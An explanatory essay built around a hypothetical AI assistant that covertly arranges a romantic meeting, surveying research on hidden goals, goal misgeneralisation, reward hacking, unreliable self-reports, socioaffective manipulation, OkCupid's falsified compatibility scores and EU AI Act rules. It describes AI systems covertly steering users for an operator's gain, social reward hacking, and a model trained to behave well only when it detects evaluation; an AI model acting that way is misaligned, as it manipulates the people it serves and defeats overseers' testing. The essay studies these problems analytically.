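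Failure is hard to interpret too, because a system may lack the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring how fully models use the abilities they are known to have. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not use them fully. An assistant might be able to find Ben, read a calendar and write a persuasive message, but not combine these abilities to arrange a meeting.

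### How a learned goal can differ from the training objective

An assistant rewarded in training for return visits will not necessarily pursue them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, it optimises itself. Training searches for a version of a network that scores well. That network may be only a collection of useful responses, or it may itself search for actions that bring about some outcome. In the second case, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and the training process the base optimiser. The outcome a mesa-optimiser searches for may differ from the one that earned the reward.

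The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a simple example of such a difference. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the agent had not intended to get the coin, because it continued to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it. Agents that had trained with coins in many places did pursue them.

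*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this ambiguity formally. Training cannot distinguish two objectives if they have the same set of best policies in every training situation. Suppose users who met someone new during training always came back to talk about it. The objectives "Ana returns" and "Ana meets someone new" would then favour the same behaviour. If new couples later began deleting the app, an assistant that had learned to pursue new meetings would still arrange them skilfully, even though the operator would lose users.

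Newer experiments have found the same thing in other systems. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents in small simulated worlds competently pursued a proxy goal that the researchers had never used in training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that language models trained on questions where option A was always correct learned to favour that position instead of the correct answer. They also did this on questions unlike those in their training.

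In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps the model picked up the key because keys are so often useful in games and stories. An assistant could similarly tend to arrange introductions that a user doesn't need, because lonely people in stories so often need them.

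Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered some of the model's planned moves and a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. The equivalent for Ana's assistant would be finding information about Ben's whereabouts in its internal activity while it writes to Ana, since an assistant acting out of habit would not need that information.

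### Hidden from whom?

In the one-sided version, Ana knows that the assistant is looking for a partner for her, and the goal is hidden only from Ben. An undisclosed instruction is hidden from both of them but not from the operator, who wrote it.

A learned goal can also be hidden from the operator. The operator's files might specify a reward for return visits and contain nothing about Ben. In the slot-machine experiment, the engagement algorithm kept some players' payoffs near the value of an outside option it had no information about, so nobody could have found that value by reading the algorithm's target.

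The assistant could have a hidden goal even in the open version. Ana and Ben both know that the assistant is introducing them. They may not know that it passed over a better match for Ana because that match would have made her less likely to come back to the assistant. In that case, they agreed to meet without knowing why the assistant paired them.

The system may also not mention the goal when it explains its behavior. If Ana asks why the assistant mentioned the shop, it may reply that the shop has her book, which is true but may not be the reason. The assistant isn't necessarily lying, because the process that produces the explanation may have no access to the process that produced the suggestion.

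Evidence on whether models can report such things is mixed. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a version with a planted hidden objective, of the kind auditors use for practice, on 22 yes-or-no questions about their goals and training. Both versions answered unreliably, and the paper concluded that simple self-reports would often contain too many errors for real audits. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that models' descriptions of their own traits do not reliably match their behaviour.

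Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a decision task that gave them particular preferences. With enough training, models began to report these preferences correctly without being trained to report them. In the accurate models, the parts of the network that contributed to the decision were more similar to those that contributed to the report. This suggests a way to check an assistant's explanation independently, but so far only for simple preferences in a controlled setting.

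Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four dimensions, and a hidden goal is only part of the picture. They ask whether training rewards the behaviour (incentive), whether the system reasons or plans about how the behaviour serves an objective (intent), how unaware people are of its attempt to influence them (covertness), and whether it leaves them worse off (harm). The three versions of the bookshop story compare as follows:

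| Dimension | Open | One-sided | Unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Present if introductions raise the reward | Present if introductions raise the reward | Present if meetings raise the reward, though nobody credits the assistant |
| Intent | Likely, since both asked for a meeting | Likely, since Ana asked for one | Depends on the explanation: present with a learned goal, absent with a habit |
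| Covertness | Low about the meeting, possibly high about the choice of match | High for Ben | High for both |
| Harm | A bad match, though both could refuse | Ben may be worse off and could not refuse the introduction | Either may be worse off and neither could refuse |

If the system arranges encounters unasked, whether it acts from habit or from a learned goal affects whether the behavior counts as intentional, but not whether it counts as covert or harmful. In either case, Ben could complain that nobody asked him. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system's intent does not excuse its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe.

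Covertness is also hard to measure. Ben may be wrong about how the assistant works, and asking him whether it arranged his meeting with Ana may prompt him to say yes.

### Doubts about goals, and why they may not matter

People readily see intentions. Dennett's essay opens with Somerset Maugham's tale of a servant in Baghdad who takes a gesture from Death as a threat and flees to Samarra. Death had only been startled to see him in Baghdad, because they had an appointment that night in Samarra.

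*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals people did not intend, may be making this mistake. It compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

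Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its results in mental terms without justification. They point out that a model with contradictory instructions about whether to shut down may waver, just as it might waver between two desserts, but only the first case sounds sinister. They also compare models to actors, since we can't tell from an actor's performance as a gangster how he behaves offstage. This supports the story explanation for Ana's assistant. It is less reassuring for Ana, because the assistant affected real people by sending them to a real shop, whatever part it was playing.

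Some researchers try to account for such doubts in their methods. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public posts for real incidents, excludes ordinary errors, behaviour that users deliberately provoked and extended role-play about AI consciousness. An investigator looking for staged romances would need similar rules to avoid counting every chatbot that had promised someone a soulmate.

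In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a high score shows only that a particular model of the system fits it well. One objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Likewise, the assistant may be trying to get Ana to meet Ben, meet any suitable man, or just leave the house. They also argue that measurement becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as Ana, Ben, and the assistant do.

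The objection about detail is less serious in practice than it sounds. If Ben went abroad and the assistant began steering Ana towards another man, we would learn that its goal did not depend on Ben in particular. That would answer a question Ben cares about, even if no experiment could decide between all the possible descriptions of the goal.

Whether the assistant really wants anything is a separate question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that sophisticated behaviour may lead people to talk about a system's intentions without being evidence that it has them. By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that almost all the theories it considers suggest that language agents can have desires. It relies partly on theories that define desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

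An operator can predict what its assistant will do without deciding whether it really has goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed test that replaces that yes-or-no question with levels. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easily diverted from it, and one at level 3 keeps to long-term plans despite mild disturbances. Regulators could require more safeguards at higher levels.

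Legal responsibility may not depend on the answer either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents liable, uses "want" only to describe behaviour. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says lawmakers could define "intent" for algorithms, or set intent aside and expect AI agents to avoid conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe the law of AI as the law of "risky agents without intentions".

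*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the European Union's AI Act treats developers as intending any outcome they could foresee, and criticises this reasoning as circular. On that reading, a company that could foresee its assistant sending lonely customers to meet unsuspecting strangers would be in much the same legal position whether the assistant had a learned goal or only a habit.

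## What separates steering from ordinary matchmaking?

Suppose Ana's sister knows Ben from work and stages the same meeting. She mentions the poetry collection to Ana and the radio manual to Ben, and tells neither of them about the other. This fits the definition of steering, because she influences their meeting for an end that they don't know about and haven't agreed to. But most people would call it meddling at worst, and if it worked, the couple probably wouldn't mind finding out. If the assistant does something worse than the sister, the difference must be in details that the definition leaves out.

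### Five possible dividing lines

One possible difference is who asked. Both people asked in the open version of the story, only Ana did in the one-sided version, and nobody did in the unasked version. But nobody asked the sister either. A request can also make things worse. If Ben has already turned Ana down twice and she asks the assistant to get him to the bookshop anyway, her request doesn't excuse what happens to him.

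Who knew about the introduction may matter more, but it may not be enough to separate steering from matchmaking. Ana and Ben both know in the open version, only Ana knows in the one-sided version, and neither knows in the unasked version. But ordinary matchmaking can also be undisclosed, since a host who seats two single guests together rarely says why. Disclosure can also fail to inform people. If the operator added a line to its terms of service about suggesting "activities that help you connect", Ana and Ben would click past it and be just as surprised.

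Ben consents only in the open version, but requiring consent would rule out too much. If a friend tells Ana that a man at the Saturday market repairs old radios, the man hasn't agreed to be mentioned, and few people would think he needed to. Someone can also consent because of a lie. For example, Ben might agree to meet Ana because the assistant falsely told him that she wants children.

A fourth criterion is whether the assistant would have chosen someone else if the operator's gain had been different. Any of the three versions could pass or fail, because what Ana and Ben asked for doesn't determine why the assistant picked Ben. The criterion should cover only whom the matchmaker picks, because a paid matchmaker also stops making introductions when the client stops paying, and people don't object to that. A city worried about its birth rate could run an assistant that secretly paired residents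 who seemed likely to have children. That would be steering, but the criterion would miss it unless we counted births as a gain, because the city's choices wouldn't depend on revenue. Outsiders would also struggle to measure whether a choice depended on the operator's gain.

The last possible difference is whether the system changed what Ana or Ben wanted. The assistant could do this in any version, for example by praising men who are good with their hands until Ana's description fitted Ben. But it could also leave her tastes alone and find him, so the unasked version need not change what either of them wants. Ordinary advice can also try to change what Ana wants, as when a sister openly tells her, "give him a chance, he grows on you."

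No single criterion separates steering from matchmaking, but the sister's case suggests which matter most. She hides the fact that she arranged the meeting, but Ana could easily guess her motive if she found out. The sister also has to live with the result, and Ana can confront her. The assistant's choice may depend on a revenue target that Ana has never heard of, and the same system can do this to a million people. Knowing that a meeting is arranged is therefore less important than knowing why, and being able to refuse on that basis.

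### OkCupid's false compatibility scores

In July 2014 Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, disclosed that the site had lied to some of its users. The site gives each pair a match percentage based on their answers to questions. Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* that the site calculates how well each person's answers satisfy the other, giving more weight to questions the other considers important, then multiplies the two percentages and takes the square root. If Ben satisfied 10 per cent of what Ana wanted and she satisfied 90 per cent of what he wanted, they would score 30 per cent.

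*We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes OkCupid's worry that its match percentage might work only because people believed it. OkCupid therefore told pairs with a true match of 30 per cent that their match was 90 per cent. It counted an exchange of four messages as a real conversation.

| Score shown to pairs with a true match of 30% | Chance of a first message | Chance that a first message led to a conversation |
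|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.2% | about 10% |
| 90% | 16.9% | 17% |

Multiplying across each row puts the chance of a conversation at about 1.4 per cent with the true score and 2.9 per cent with the false one, so the lie roughly doubled it. The company also told well-matched people that they were badly matched. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) describes a fuller test, which showed pairs with true scores of 30, 60 and 90 per cent a random score that was wrong two-thirds of the time. Pairs did best when the score was high and true, but Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

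That conclusion goes further than the data. One of Wade's readers objected that OkCupid had not published enough information to judge whether the differences were statistically significant. Four messages is also a very low threshold. One user replied to Rudder's post that she had sat through two-hour dates with people who bored her, because their scores were above 90 per cent and she hoped things would improve. The false score may have increased users' patience more than their liking for each other.

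OkCupid told users the correct percentage afterwards. In Zwillich and Rudder's interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder says this applied to every user who sent a message under a test score. Taken literally, that leaves out users who never wrote because they saw a falsely low score, and who may have missed a good partner as a result.

### LinkedIn's suggested contacts

LinkedIn has changed whom people meet on a much larger scale. Its "People You May Know" feature ranks possible contacts by combining predictions of whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will then engage with each other. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* reports that engineers adjusting this algorithm had, in effect, been running social experiments. A team led by Karthik Rajkumar and Guillaume Saint-Jacques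 later analysed five years of the results and published them in *Science* in 2022.

The experiments covered more than 20 million members. Some were randomly assigned more suggestions of people they shared few contacts with ("weak ties"), and others more suggestions of people they shared many contacts with. The larger set of experiments, in 2019, involved about 2 billion new connections and 600,000 new jobs.

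The researchers counted a connection as having helped if a member joined a contact's company at least a year after the contact started working there and at least a year after the two connected. In the 2015 data, a new contact was most likely to lead to a job if the two people had a moderate number of contacts in common. Beyond about ten, more shared contacts made a job less likely. The random assignment showed that strong ties were less useful, the opposite of what simple correlations had suggested. The results describe members who used the suggestions, and these members were somewhat younger and more active in looking for work than others.

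The two cases compare as follows on the five criteria:

| Criterion | OkCupid's false scores | LinkedIn's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Both users had joined to meet people | Members had joined a site for making contacts |
| Who knew | Users did not know the score was false until afterwards | The feature's name shows that LinkedIn picks the contacts, but not how |
| The other person's consent | They could ignore a message, but had seen the same false score | They had to accept the invitation |
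| Dependence on the operator's gain | OkCupid falsified the scores to test its own product | Predicted engagement affected the ranking |
| Altered wants | Probably, at least enough to keep people talking | No direct attempt, though it changed whom people considered |

OkCupid's experiment was steering, even though everyone involved had asked to meet people, because it misled users about the one fact they were relying on, for a purpose they didn't know about. LinkedIn's suggestions look much more like ordinary matchmaking, although members couldn't tell how much a suggestion served them and how much it served the site. LinkedIn probably affected people's lives more, since a job matters more than a four-message conversation, so steering can't be defined by the size of its effect.

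### Why happiness afterwards does not settle it

Suppose Ana and Ben are delighted with each other a year later. The assistant may have helped to create the preferences by which they now judge it, so their delight doesn't prove that it did well. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem by letting a person's ratings of the same events change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

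In an example of this kind, Ana enjoys imagining a partner but doesn't want a real one. She would rate each week alone at 2 and each week with Ben at −5. The assistant brings them together anyway, and after one week she falls in love. From then on, she rates each week with Ben at 8 and each week alone at −3. Her totals over ten weeks depend on which preferences count:

| Preferences used | Leave Ana alone | Bring her and Ben together |
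|---|---|---|
| Her original preferences throughout | 20 | −50 |
| Whatever she prefers in each week | 20 | 67 |
| The preferences she would have once in love | −30 | 80 |

The assistant should leave her alone if it goes by her original preferences, but send her to the bookshop if it goes by either of the other standards. The choice also depends on how many weeks of her ratings the assistant adds up. Over two weeks, leaving her alone would score 4 and the meeting 3, but over three weeks, leaving her alone would score 6 and the meeting 11.

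A satisfaction survey in week ten would record only the 8. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by helping them or by changing their minds.

Using the original preferences instead creates other problems. An assistant that always served Ana's first-week preferences would have an incentive to keep her from changing her mind, even if she would have come to want a partner without its influence. It might also push her into something she had longed for but would hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one.

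We also can't tell from the numbers which change of mind is legitimate. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would rate at −100 beforehand and 100 once converted. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise, which she resents until she has begun. The two examples are mathematically identical, but most people would object to what happens to Bob and many would approve of what happens to Diana. Likewise, Ana's ratings could be the same whether a sister was coaxing her out of a long period of grief or a company was trying to keep her as a subscriber.

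Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most protective standard lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would favour the result over having no AI. In the example, Ana's original preferences rule out the meeting. If she had wanted a partner from the start and rated each week with Ben at 5, both sets of preferences would favour it. In practice, this standard often prevents the AI from acting at all. It also has to cover Ben, whose ratings the example leaves out.

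The longer Ana talks to the assistant, the more it can affect those ratings. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that it isn't enough to check whether an AI satisfies a user's preferences, because a lasting relationship with the AI helps form them. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other socially and emotionally. They call the main danger "social reward hacking", which is an AI's use of social cues to gain a short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. They think this may be most worrying when neither the AI nor the user intends it.

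They describe three dilemmas for the user. The first is whether an AI should serve present wishes or long-term good, which is Ana's problem in the table. The second is how people can keep making their own choices when an AI helps shape what they want. The third is how to balance an AI's company with human company. An assistant that found Ben for Ana would do well on the third, because it would give her a human relationship, but it would do badly on the second.

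The paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and concentrates on one user and one AI. It mentions chatbots that interfere with human relationships, such as by telling people to leave their wives, but does not account for someone like Ben, whom an assistant brings into a user's life.

### The case for keeping it secret

A defender of the assistant could argue that Ana and Ben are happy partly because of the secrecy. If they had known about the arrangement, each would have compared the other with the description and quickly found fault, or they might not have come. People are more forgiving when they meet by chance, and few couples would give up their marriage to have known more on the first evening.

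More information may lead people to reject partners whose company they would enjoy, and OkCupid has some evidence for this. On 15 January 2013 it removed all photographs from the site for seven hours. When it restored them, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had started without photographs, and Rudder reports that those conversations "melted away". OkCupid also had a blind-date app, whose users generally enjoyed their dates however good-looking their partner was. Yet the women who used the app were as selective about looks online as everyone else.

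The people who used the blind-date app knew they were going on a date and had agreed not to know what their partner looked like, and they still enjoyed themselves. Ana could similarly give the assistant permission to introduce her to people without warning, and she would keep most of the surprise. If the operator thinks she would refuse permission, the claim that she would have wanted the secret is much weaker.

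Someone who values autonomy could reply that Ana lost something even if she never misses it. Kirk and colleagues describe autonomy as making choices that are genuinely one's own "rather than brought about through the agency of another". Ana chose to talk to Ben, and nobody made her fall in love. But before she moved in with him, she would surely have wanted to know that a company had picked him, and perhaps why. If the assistant had picked Ben because a better match would have led her to cancel her subscription, her happiness with him wouldn't make that reason acceptable to her.

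Ben can also complain that the assistant started with Ana's description, rather than with what he wanted, and searched for someone who fitted it. It used his evening, and possibly his marriage, to satisfy another customer. His happiness now may be real, but it can't show that he would have agreed beforehand. If he left his wife for Ana, his wishes have changed, and he is now glad that nobody asked for the consent he would have refused.

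The defence also covers only the couple. In the earlier invented scheme, 10,000 attempted pairs sent about 4,000 people to a bookshop and produced one couple. The others also acted on a suggestion without knowing its purpose. Most of them lost only an hour, and many bought a book they liked, so the wrong to each was small. But the couple's gratitude doesn't show that everyone else the system steered would approve.

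### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the ban applies only when all of these conditions are met.

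The company need not have intended the distortion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers changed the original proposal so that a harmful effect is enough. According to DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on the ban require only that the system uses the manipulative techniques, even if no human intended to deceive.

The rule would still be hard to apply to the bookshop messages. Everything the assistant told Ana and Ben was true, and each could make a sensible decision about whether to buy a book. A court would have to accept that omitting the purpose of the trip was a deceptive technique and that it seriously impaired that decision. A false compatibility score like OkCupid's would be a clearer case of deception, but sending four messages to a poor match would rarely cause significant harm.

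Harm is probably the bigger obstacle. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and relevant factors include its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. If Ana and Ben are happy and nobody else suffers, the ban almost certainly doesn't apply. If the assistant sent Ana to meet a violent man, or if Ben's wife lost her home, there would be significant harm, and the rule covers harm to "another person". The ban would still apply only if its other conditions were met.

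The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions but "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning", as DLA Piper quotes them. The open version could qualify if the assistant told Ana and Ben why it had paired them, but the unasked version could not. That alone doesn't make the unasked version illegal. The Act doesn't seem to ban a secret introduction that is harmless, even though the guidelines don't seem to approve it.

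The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the rule authoritatively. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the ban in force. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment adds two prohibitions from 2 December 2026. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no formal enforcement action over any prohibited practice as of April 2026, so courts have had little chance to settle how the rule applies to cases like this one.

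The Bundesnetzagentur says the bans are meant to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". That is very close to Ben's complaint. But if he is happy with Ana and nobody else has suffered, he has no case under this rule, however the assistant chose him, because the harm condition isn't met.

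## Why is the goal hard to read from behaviour?

Ben can object to how the assistant chose him only if he finds out, and all he has is a tip about a radio manual. Even someone with far more information, such as a record of every introduction a service has made, might be unable to tell what the service was trying to achieve, because different objectives often lead to the same choices and some meetings look arranged when nobody arranged them.

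### Two rules that make the same choice

Suppose a matchmaking service has two candidates for Ana, with match qualities of 0.3 and 0.5. A service rule picks the best match, so it picks the second candidate. An engagement rule picks the candidate most likely to bring Ana back, using the return curve u(1 − u), where u is match quality. The first candidate scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so this rule also picks the second candidate.

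If a candidate with a match quality of 0.9 is added, the service rule switches to him. The engagement rule scores him at only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so it stays with the candidate at 0.5.

With this curve, the engagement rule always picks the candidate closest to 0.5, so the two rules disagree only when someone else is closer to 0.5 than the best candidate. They always agree when nobody is better than 0.5, and sometimes agree even when somebody is. If the candidates are 0.3 and 0.6, for instance, both rules pick 0.6. A researcher who studied the service in a small town where nobody was better than 0.5 could record ten thousand introductions without learning which rule it followed.

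A few introductions on which the rules disagree would be much more informative. Suppose the researcher initially considers the rules equally likely, and prediction errors make either rule choose wrongly one time in five. The ten thousand introductions on which the rules agree leave the odds even. But if the service can choose between a candidate at 0.5 and one at 0.9, it is four times as likely to pick the 0.5 under the engagement rule. Three such choices would make the odds 64 to 1 in favour of that rule, if the errors are independent. If an excellent candidate turns up once in every hundred introductions, the researcher would need about 300 introductions to observe three of these choices.

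The researcher would also have to know that the third candidate was a 0.9, which the speed-dating results suggest is very hard to predict. The service has the same difficulty. If it is designed to find Ana the best match but underrates excellent candidates, it will keep picking the 0.5 candidate, just as the engagement rule would.

### Working backwards from choices to objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterise all the rewards that would make a given policy optimal. The basic difficulty is that there are usually many. One is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good.

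Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. In the first example, 0.5 scores 0.2 higher than 0.3 under the service rule. Under the engagement rule it scores 0.04 higher, or 0.16 higher if we rescale that rule's scores to run from 0 to 1. The method would therefore favour the service rule, even if the company was using the engagement rule. It gives a definite answer without any new evidence about the company.

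*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what several kinds of data leave ambiguous about a system's goal, even when the data is unlimited. If a system always acts optimally, and sometimes takes each of the equally good options, its policy shows which actions are best in each situation but not how much better they are than the alternatives.

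A system that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal, if it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose there are three candidates of quality 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the odds of choosing one over another grow exponentially with the difference in their scores. We could tune both rules to pick 0.5 about seven times as often as 0.3. The service rule would then also pick 0.3 about seven times as often as 0.1, because the gaps in quality are equal. The engagement rule would pick 0.3 about 400 times as often as 0.1, because the gap between its two lower scores is three times as large as the gap between its two higher ones. An observer who saw enough choices could therefore distinguish the rules without ever seeing an excellent candidate.

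This works only if the mistakes follow that formula. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour is unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly. For example, a service might overlook the man at 0.1 because his profile has no photograph.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. One assistant might get a point when Ana returns to the app. Another might get 0.3 points when she meets Ben, then 0.7 more if she returns, or lose the 0.3 if she doesn't. With no discount for delay, both get a total of one point if she returns and none if she doesn't. They have the same reasons to act in every situation, so observers couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour, and the people affected by it wouldn't need to.

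Other differences between goals show in behaviour only when circumstances change. Suppose two assistants each earn 0.2 points for recommending a film. The first earns 0.1 points for recommending the bookshop, whatever happens there. The second earns 1 point if that recommendation leads Ana to meet Ben, and nothing otherwise. If one bookshop recommendation in ten leads to a meeting, recommending the shop earns each assistant 0.1 points on average, so both recommend films.

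Then Ben takes a job at the shop, and nine in ten recommendations to go there would lead to a meeting. The first assistant still recommends films. For the second, recommending the shop now has an expected reward of 0.9 points, so it sends Ana there. Someone who had watched it recommend films for years would have had no warning of this. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. If a reward can depend on what happens after an action, then for any behaviour in situations where the consequences of actions have changed, some reward favours that behaviour and also fits everything seen so far.

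The remedy is to watch the same system in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that this can resolve the ambiguity for systems that randomise their choices in a certain way, if the observer sees the same reward pursued in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards. Ben's new job is a useful change of environment, but an outsider can't arrange one and may wait a long time for a similar change.

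### When competence is also unknown

Changing the environment may not reveal a system's goal if we don't know how well the system pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns: a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any policy.

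Every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is short, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed actions anyway. The assistant's messages to Ana and Ben would therefore fit a system that aims to bring them together and is good at it, but also one that aims to keep them apart and does exactly the wrong thing every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second explanation, though it sounds ridiculous, can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn the sensible explanation into the ridiculous one with very little extra code, by reversing the reward and making the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. Some useless explanations are among the shortest of all, such as that the assistant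 only ever wants to do exactly what it is doing. The researchers also argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are probably longer than these.

People still often agree about what others want. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people must therefore share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. For an AI assistant, a natural assumption is that it is about as competent at matchmaking as at similar tasks. If an assistant that can coordinate six people's diaries for a business meeting brings Ana and Ben together, it probably wasn't trying to keep them apart. The assumption is less helpful for choosing between the service rule and the engagement rule, because even a very capable system may be bad at predicting love.

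Armstrong and Mindermann also give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think four tens unlikely. Or she may want Bob himself, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and be flattering him by letting him win a large pot. She makes the same call whether she wants to win the hand or lose it.

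If Alice were a computer program, the code might settle the question. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards, and the other from Bob's behaviour. The researchers caution that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest. The parts of a neural network have no labels, so reading an assistant's goal from its internal workings would be harder.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

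An observer who knows the system's goal and competence may still fail to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how each treatment affects its present patients and tries to maximise their average outcome, measured from 0 to 1. The hospital then wants to use it for people who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.

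The researchers construct two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data equally well but disagree about which of two treatments is better for the new patients. Observers can't tell which model the AI has learned. They can only conclude that it would expect the second treatment's advantage over the first to be between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases, the limits are tight enough to rule out a choice, which could be a valuable guarantee if the choice were dangerous.

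Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal how much harm an AI expects its decisions to cause. So in Ben's case, even a complete record of the assistant's suggestions might not show whether it expected the meeting to end his marriage.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that good behaviour in a finite set of tests cannot establish good behaviour elsewhere if the system can respond to signs that it is being tested. To show that such a system is possible, the paper describes a small Llama model trained to comply when a prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implies one. Tests can still catch a matchmaker that misbehaves during them, but one that behaved well whenever a researcher was watching would pass.

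One way to handle this ambiguity is to measure it. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares replies from a language model with replies from a version trained to be less toxic, and calculates how probable it is that each of many possible rewards explains the difference. It then repeats the calculation with new replies, starting each round from the previous result. If the range of plausible rewards keeps narrowing, the evidence is reducing the ambiguity, but if it widens, the evidence may conflict or the model of the reward may be wrong.

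The researchers then trained the original model on the reward they had inferred. Toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real reward, which suggests that they had recovered something close to it. But they could check their answer because they had chosen the real reward themselves. The method also judged separate replies of only 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, whereas the bookshop plan involves two people's chats over several days, and either message would look innocent on its own.

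### Ten lucky meetings a week

Ana has met a man who closely fits a description she gave an AI. That can happen by chance, so she doesn't know whether there is anything to explain, while researchers who study the assistant's messages at least know which behaviour they are trying to explain.

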